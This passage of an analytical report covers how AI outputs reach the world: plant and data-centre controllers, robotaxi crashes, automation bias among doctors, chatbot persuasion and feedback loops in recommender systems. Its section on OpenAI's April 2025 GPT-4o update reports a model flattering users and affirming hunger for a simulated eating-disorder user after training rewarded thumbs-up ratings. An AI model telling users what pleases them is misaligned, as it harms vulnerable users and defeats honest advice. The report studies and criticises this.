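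Before connecting the model to the valves, the engineers ran it on past operating data to see how it would have handled problems. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain, they went back to training. For the next six months the model only gave advice, and operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system by hand. The engineers therefore used the same model at two degrees of control, and they had a six-month record of its advice on the real column before its mistakes could reach a valve without an operator's approval.

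Direct control first ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in ENEOS's production technology department, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that nobody took manual control during that time and that every product met its specification. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS had formally adopted the system. The company reported that the system ran stably while outside temperatures varied by about 40 degrees between winter and summer, and that the same model still worked after engineers had modified the plant. Sakura said that, counting from the first test, the system had been in operation for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

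Rules limit what the model may command, and the plant's alarms and interlocks work as they did before. Operators can switch the model off at any time, but somebody then has to go back to adjusting two of this column's valves every 15 minutes. ENEOS and Yokogawa both cite the retirement of experienced operators as a reason for wanting the AI, and those are the people best able to take over from it. If the model runs for ten years without trouble, the plant may have few operators left who have ever controlled the column by hand.

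All the performance figures come from the company that sells the system and the company that runs it. The best-known figure is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the cut is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it does not apply to the whole plant. The comparison is also with manual control, and it is unknown how much of the saving a better conventional controller could have achieved, though ENEOS picked this column because conventional methods had not solved the problem.

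Four years without trouble is good evidence that a learned controller can run two valves on one well-studied column. It is weaker evidence about the model alone, because neither company reports how often the rule-based limits overrode a command or how close the process came to triggering an interlock. The model is very reliable if the limits never overrode a command, but if they did so every week, the engineers who wrote them deserve most of the credit. An outside reviewer would need those figures before recommending the same model for a process with weaker limits.

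Yokogawa has since applied the algorithm to a larger process. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated FKDPP controllers now run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, usually with an amine solvent. Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. It introduced the controllers in three phases, as Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when the project was announced. Cook (2025) gives the claimed savings as 10–15% of amine and steam and about 5% of power. Using several controllers on one process adds a complication that a single column does not have, because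 each controller's commands disturb the conditions that the others are meant to hold steady.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google went from advice to control for a different reason. In 2016 it began using an AI system that recommended settings for the fans, pumps and other equipment that cool its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) put the saving at around 40% of the energy used for cooling. But staff found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could apply the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that does this.

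Every five minutes, the system sends a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards any action it has low confidence in. From the rest, it picks the one that should use the least energy within a list of safety constraints and sends it to the data centre. The local control system there checks the instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao call this direct control. They do not say whether an action is a setpoint or a motor speed, so it could belong to either of the last two degrees on Yokogawa's scale.

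If the AI breaks a constraint, the data centre automatically switches to a neutral state. The switch is gradual because a sudden change would disturb the cooling. Staff can also turn off AI control at any time, and ordinary automatic rules then run the equipment. Google's fallback is therefore much less demanding than the one at ENEOS, where the AI replaced a person.

Google kept the new system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. In the first nine months, the improvement over past performance rose from 12% to about 30%. These are Google's own figures, and they may not use the same baseline as the earlier 40%. The system also surprised the operators by making colder water than usual in winter, when the cold weather meant this took less energy. That saved energy, but a learned controller could equally find an energy-saving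 setting that wears out a pump. The local constraints block such a setting only if someone thought to include limits that protect the pump.

### Why a late correction can make things worse

Because of the five-minute cycle, an instruction may be based on a reading that is several minutes old. Much longer delays are common in plants, where a large tank may take an hour to respond to a valve. Delay postpones each correction and, if the controller reacts strongly enough, turns it into a new and larger error.

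The simplest model of this has one equation:

dx/dt = −K x(t − d)

Here x is the error, such as how many degrees too hot a tank is, and t is time in minutes. The left side is the rate at which the error changes. On the right, x(t − d) is the error d minutes ago, which is the latest reading the controller has. K is the strength of the controller's response. With K = 0.1 per minute, the controller cools the tank by 1 degree a minute when the reading is 10 degrees too high.

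Without a delay, the error shrinks towards zero for any positive K, and a larger K makes it shrink faster. With a delay, the controller keeps cooling after the tank has reached the right temperature, because its reading still shows a hot tank. The temperature overshoots, and then the controller heats for too long.

At one strength, these swings neither die away nor grow. We can find it by trying a steady wave, x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast the wave repeats. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), and the right side of the equation becomes −K cos(ωt − ωd). The two sides match if ω equals K and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωd = π/2 and the cosine turns into sin(ωt). Together, these conditions give Kd = π/2, or about 1.57. Control is stable only while Kd stays below that number.

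For a delay of 10 minutes, the limit on K is about 0.157 per minute. The table is for a tank that has been 10 degrees too hot for some time when the controller starts.

| | K = 0.1 per minute | K = 0.2 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| K times d | 1.0, below the limit | 2.0, above the limit |
| Start | 10 degrees too hot | 10 degrees too hot |
| First swing | 5 degrees too cold after 20 minutes | 15 degrees too cold after 15 minutes |
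| Second swing | 2.4 degrees too hot after 43 minutes | 21 degrees too hot after 34 minutes |
| Third swing | 1.1 degrees too cold after 67 minutes | 29 degrees too cold after 53 minutes |

The weaker controller reaches the right temperature after 10 minutes and then settles. The stronger one gets there in 5, but the temperature then swings further each time, doing more harm with every swing. Each of its commands still looks sensible to someone who sees only the reading that prompted it, because the controller always cools a tank that reads hot and heats one that reads cold. In a real plant, the swings would stop growing once the valve was moving between fully open and fully shut, or once an interlock stopped the process.

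A safe controller can also become unsafe without any change to its software. If a partly blocked pipe doubles the delay from 10 minutes to 20, the controller with K = 0.1 has a product of 2.0 and starts to swing out of control. Inspecting the program would reveal no fault. Real processes are more complicated than this equation, and good controllers allow for a known delay by predicting its effect. But a controller that predicts from the wrong delay can also become unstable.

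This matters for models that learn on a simulator, as FKDPP did. If the simulated column responds faster than the real one, the model can learn to correct too strongly. Robotics researchers call such mismatches between simulation and the world the "reality gap", and *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a source of accidental injury. During the six months of advice at ENEOS, operators could notice overly strong corrections. This was only a partial test, though, because they carried out only the commands they accepted, so the model never controlled the column on its own during that time.

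### Damage beyond the valve

An actuator that works correctly can still destroy the equipment around it. In May 2026, the cold rooms at an Israeli food producer began to warm up. Refrigeration engineers expected a mechanical fault but found that an intruder had reprogrammed the controllers. The two published accounts, Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* and Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, both rely on the security firm Profero, which handled the response and blamed a group directed by the Iranian state. Neither account describes any use of AI, but the attack is relevant because the intruder did the damage with the kinds of command that anyone or anything controlling the plant can send.

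The site had two refrigeration systems, both using carbon dioxide as the refrigerant. On the older one, the intruder changed setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also erased the controller's configuration, switched the motorised valves to manual and fixed them open. These valves normally maintain the pressure in the gas cooler, where the hot refrigerant gives off heat, and in the receiver, the tank that stores the refrigerant. With them open, the relief valves vented carbon dioxide into the air. The compressors were built for gas, and liquid hardly compresses. According to Help Net Security, liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them.

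The engineers had to replace three lost compressors with ones that did not match the originals, so they reworked the whole system over most of a week. They also had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to learn which input or output it served. The intruder had also changed the central controller's password, so the staff could not reverse the commands while the damage was happening.

The intruder could harm the compressors, the refrigerant and the food through the valves. The protection thresholds did not help because they were settings in the same controller that the intruder had taken over. The relief valves did open, but they guard against excess pressure and do not keep liquid out of a compressor. Help Net Security argues that such attacks are rare because few attackers know enough engineering to break a machine on purpose. A faulty or badly trained controller can break one by accident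 if it sends the wrong combination of commands once and no independent safeguard stops it.

Later in 2026, attacks on European supermarkets did damage by changing setpoints instead. In October and November, intruders raised the temperatures of fridges and freezers over the internet, first in hundreds of shops in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and then in more than 40 stores across seven countries. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that experts found no evidence of AI. One Swedish store had its freezers set to 50 degrees Celsius, and an Athens butcher had a unit set to 150. The title of ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* identifies the missing safeguard, a limit on setpoints that applies no matter who sends the command.

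Cold food takes time to warm, which gave the shops time to respond. The Athens butcher lost no meat, although his technician needed two hours to regain control. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports that the attack affected 23 stores of the Swedish chain ICA, eight of which had to throw food away. Not everyone heard in time to benefit from the delay. Managers of the Belgian chain Delhaize got a text message warning at about four in the morning, some two hours after the attack seems to have begun.

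### When pulling over was the dangerous choice

Unlike an industrial plant, which can usually fall back on a known safe state, a vehicle has no single state that is safe everywhere, because the people around it move. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles (12 kilometres) an hour.

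The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Their reports, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that the car had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software responded to some collisions by leaving the traffic lane, which makes sense when a damaged car is blocking the road and nobody is under it. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because its diagnostics treated a mismatch in its wheel speeds as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

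In STPA terms, pulling over was an unsafe control action, a command that is harmful in some circumstances, and the cause was a wrong process model, the software's picture of the road. The steering and motor carried out the software's commands. That picture included the woman while she was in front of the car but not once she was underneath, although she was then the person any movement would hurt most. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The recall notice, filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the defect in the same way, saying that after certain crashes a car might try to pull over when it should stay where it was.

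The woman survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not shown it the dragging at a meeting the day after the accident. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to play officials the full video over poor internet connections and had not told them what it showed. The company's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report, and paid a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. A regulator controls a fleet through permits and recalls, and it depends on feedback as a thermostat does. The DMV says it received the full video on 13 October, so for about ten days it knew only part of what had happened.

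### Robotaxis and robots since then

The same manoeuvre had a different result after a collision in January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and a robotaxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, hit the child. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that the child got up and walked to the pavement with minor injuries. The car stayed still at first and then moved to the side of the road, which was safe because the child was no longer near the wheels. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school.

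Single accidents are weak evidence of how often robotaxis hurt people. In the largest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's robotaxis had 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the researchers work for Waymo and their result depends on how they estimated the human rate. The distance is also too short to compare death rates reliably, since American drivers have roughly one fatal crash every 80 million miles. Crash rates also don't measure other effects on traffic.

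On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo explained afterwards that so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, leaving cars stopped at junctions and adding to the congestion. Waiting for confirmation is cautious for one car, but when much of a fleet did it during a blackout, it blocked roads and delayed other drivers, though the decision had nothing to do with them.

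Industrial robots have a longer record than robotaxis. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched American records for 1992 to 2017 and found 41 workplace deaths that involved robots. Most of the robots were fixed in place and struck the worker while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. Few of these machines can have used learned control, so the deaths are weak evidence about AI. They do show that technicians are at risk when they work inside the barrier, and a list of targets can easily omit them because nobody stands there during normal production. Perlo and colleagues cite several recent reports that injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Such a rise could come from robots hitting people, which a more careful steering program would prevent, or from people working faster to keep up with the robots, which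 it would not.

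## When a person carries out or absorbs the output

When the ENEOS model only gave advice, the operators acted as its actuators by carrying that advice out. A doctor who prescribes the drug a program suggests plays the same role, as does a benefits officer who signs a decision software has drafted. Reading the advice also changes what these people believe, and the change can outlast the decision. Such a change can matter even if a reader does nothing at the time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister may take no action that evening but think worse of her afterwards.

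Unlike a valve, a person can reject an AI's output. Rejecting bad advice prevents errors, but rejecting good advice loses its benefit, so the value of this safeguard depends on how often people do each. A doctor who ignored every suggestion would avoid the program's errors but gain nothing from it. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

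### Following bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, such as a recorded allergy to the recommended drug. In an error of omission, the clinician misses the allergy because the software gave no warning.

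The effect can be large. The review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The product did not exist, so the figures measure trust in something presented as AI, not the effect of a real tool.

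*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the reasoning.

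The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physician's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since the advice contained errors in only half the cases, the 14-point average difference implies a drop of about 28 points on those cases, provided the two groups did equally well on the rest.

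Automation bias may explain only part of that drop. The comparison group had sound advice on all six cases, so a physician who rejected a planted error and reasoned alone could still score lower than a colleague who had been given the right answer. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among trained doctors who are free to ignore it. Because nobody worked without advice, the trial can't be used to determine whether they would have done better without AI.

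The layout of the advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group had no AI. The other groups saw uncorrected GPT-4 answers in one of three layouts: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two layouts did not reliably improve accuracy.

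When both GPT-4's leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis, with or without written-out reasoning, did so about 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written-out reasoning helps doctors detect errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone, since radiologists repeated wrong answers equally often with and without the reasoning. The advantage of reasoning over the diagnosis alone probably has other causes. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%), and radiologists accepted its correct answers more readily when they saw that reasoning. Some of the matching errors may be mistakes that the radiologists would have made unaided.

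Warnings can reduce the damage from incorrect AI recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families, so a mistake that all three shared would get a green light.

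### What a reviewer lets through

Organisations often rely on a person to check an AI's outputs before anyone acts on them. The number of errors that get past this person is

errors let through = N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of decisions, e is the share of outputs that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. Suppose a program drafts 100 decisions a day, 5% of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Of the five errors, two get through. The table shows what can happen when the number of decisions rises tenfold.

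| Decisions a day | Outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors let through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 60% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 60% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 96% | 2 |

In the second row, ten times as many errors get through, even though neither the program nor the reviewer has become less accurate. Halving the program's error rate would still leave five times as many as before. To keep the number of missed errors at two, the reviewer would have to catch 96% of them. A single reviewer is more likely to catch a smaller share than before, because an eight-hour day allows nearly five minutes for each of 100 decisions but less than half a minute for each of 1,000.

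A catch rate of 60% is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 rejected its wrong diagnoses between 20% and 75% of the time, depending on the layout and on whether the explanation was sound. These figures overstate how many errors they corrected, since a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may choose another. A program also tends to repeat its errors. If it uses an outdated dose limit and the reviewer does not know that the limit has changed, the reviewer will miss every resulting error.

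Whether the larger system does more harm overall depends on what it replaced. If people working alone used to make the other 900 decisions and got 5% wrong, they made 45 errors a day. With the two that got past the reviewer, the old total was 47, so the new total of 20 is an improvement. If nobody made those decisions before, all 18 additional errors are new harm.

### When advice helps and when people ignore it

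The largest body of evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow warning. They must read and acknowledge a red warning before they continue, but they still make the decision.

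*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. The reviewers judged care from the clinicians' notes, so better notes could account for part of the improvement.

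In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's audit notes described many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct and useful advice. For the replacement, Penda tried running the check when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs as soon as the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda also had to make red warnings rarer, because clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often.

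The tool changed the clinicians' habits as well as their decisions. During the study, the share of visits that drew a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid problems before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a warning. Overall, the effect on their habits was probably beneficial in this case.

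A later randomised trial at Penda, covering more than 9,600 people at 16 clinics, tested whether the tool benefited patients. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better clinical decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes. The medical site ReachMD gives the rate of treatment failure as 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failures were so rare that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. The trial therefore cannot distinguish a small benefit from none. Individual patients may still benefit greatly. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Nairobi clinician credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

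Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians a language model and the others only conventional resources. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

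In everyday work, clinicians often rewrite AI text or leave it unused. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always edited them before sending. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. The researchers could not distinguish notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes written by doctors who did not, and so found no sign of copying.

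These results fit together if people tend to rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. How much they feel AI influenced them may not help them tell these cases apart. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI use was associated with higher accuracy overall, but 65 students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did.

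### An update that flattered its users

A general chatbot's answer can affect a user's mood and beliefs even when, unlike a diagnostic tool's output, it isn't meant to change a decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied lines that celebrated hunger.

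The cause was partly what OpenAI had trained the model to do. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

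OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

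Those signals were a poor test for flattery because users give good ratings to answers that please them. They also came too early, since a user can press thumbs-up within seconds, but the consequences of leaving a job on a chatbot's encouragement may take months to appear.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could expose a very large number of people to the faulty model.

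The company then changed how it approves models. It promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when user tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and said this had not been a primary focus.

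OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it uses. This should help with regret that sets in after a few weeks, but a person can remain satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many users acted on a bad answer, so it leaves the size of the harm unknown.

### AI against expert persuaders

Researchers have measured changes of belief more precisely in experiments on deliberate persuasion. The largest comparison of AI with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

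In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the shifts in the table are relative to that group.

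| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
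| Professional canvassers | 19 | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best persuaders in every expert group could win up to £1,000, but the researchers found no individual who reliably did better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. These limits changed several things at once, so the result does not prove that the claims persuaded people. But across 13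 groups of conversations, the groups with more claims produced larger shifts.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false, so a reader's own judgement is a weak safeguard against a model that uses false claims to persuade.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. People may be harder to persuade when the sum is larger.

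Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them rerated the proposals. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on participants' donations.

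The experiment's conditions also favoured the AI. Participants were paid volunteers who kept reading long messages from a stranger, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade by giving information. Chatbots usually have no such instruction in ordinary use, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which everyday exchanges about politics shifted people's views. Friends, doctors and others whom people already trust may be more persuasive than the humans in this experiment. However, someone who talks to a chatbot every day gets far more exposure than these participants did. Researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

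## When outputs change the audience they are measured on

In the persuasion experiments, people talked to models that had finished training, so nothing a participant said could change the model. Users of a social media feed, however, supply data for its next version. If the feed changes what they like, the company trains and tests the next version on people the last one influenced.

### Around the loop of a feed

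A *recommender system* is the software that chooses what to show each user in a feed, from far more posts than anyone could read. Suppose a woman watches a whole video about restoring old furniture. When she next opens the app, a model predicts how likely she is to click on, like or finish each of several thousand posts. The software ranks the posts by these predictions and shows her the top thirty or so, including more about furniture. The company records which ones she watches and which she scrolls past, and adds this to the data for training the next model. Platforms choose posts largely by the views, clicks and watch time they expect each one to attract, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

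These records contain no reactions to the gardening videos the system never showed her, so a wrong guess that she dislikes gardening can go uncorrected for years. They also don't separate the tastes she brought to the app from those she acquired there. After six months of furniture videos, she may own a sander and have a real interest in the subject. The system's prediction is then accurate, but the records cannot show how much of her interest came from the feed.

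A ranking system influences a user's tastes as well as learning from them. It also influences the people who make posts, since they can see which posts reached a large audience and make more like them. Users' interests and creators' habits change slowly, so a week of clicks is too early a test of a new ranking, just as an instant thumbs-up is too early a test of a chatbot's advice.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

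In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default on a loan and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when drivers avoid a road because heavy traffic is forecast and the road stays clear.

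Companies usually deal with changing data by *retraining*, or fitting the model again to recent records. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which engineers fit a model to the data and deploying the model then changes the data. The cycle may or may not settle.

An invented case shows what decides it. A platform predicts how many minutes a day its users will spend on sports videos, and shows more of these videos when the prediction is higher. Users would watch for 10 minutes if the prediction were zero, and each predicted minute adds s minutes:

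average viewing = 10 + s × last prediction

At each retraining, the new prediction is the average viewing since the last one. The table starts from a model that predicts 10 minutes.

| Model | Prediction if s = 0.5 | Prediction if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 22 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Fifth | 19.4 | 74.4 |

With s = 0.5, the prediction settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 is 20. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 20. With s = 1.2, every extra predicted minute brings 1.2 minutes of extra viewing, so the prediction rises by a larger amount with each retraining. Real viewing would level off once people ran out of time or interest.

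In this example s is the *sensitivity*, a measure of how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues define it for any model by writing θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. The sensitivity is at most ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The term ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two models' settings. W is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of data. If each set is a heap of sand, W is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, measured as the amount of sand moved times the distance. A small ε means that similar models produce similar data.

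Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Both constants describe the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model's settings change. β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change. For the sports videos, the loss is the squared difference between prediction and viewing, so γ and β are both 2. The limit on sensitivity is therefore 1, so a sensitivity of 0.5 is below the limit and one of 1.2 is above it.

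Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Successive models then alternate forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. A traffic forecast that every driver acted on would behave the same way, predicting a jam one day and a clear road the next, and being wrong every day.

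A loop that settles can still have a large effect on people. At 20 minutes, the predictions are right on average and further retraining changes nothing, but users watch twice as much sport as they would if the prediction were zero. An engineer who monitored only accuracy would see the errors shrink with each new model and might conclude that the system was learning more about its users' tastes.

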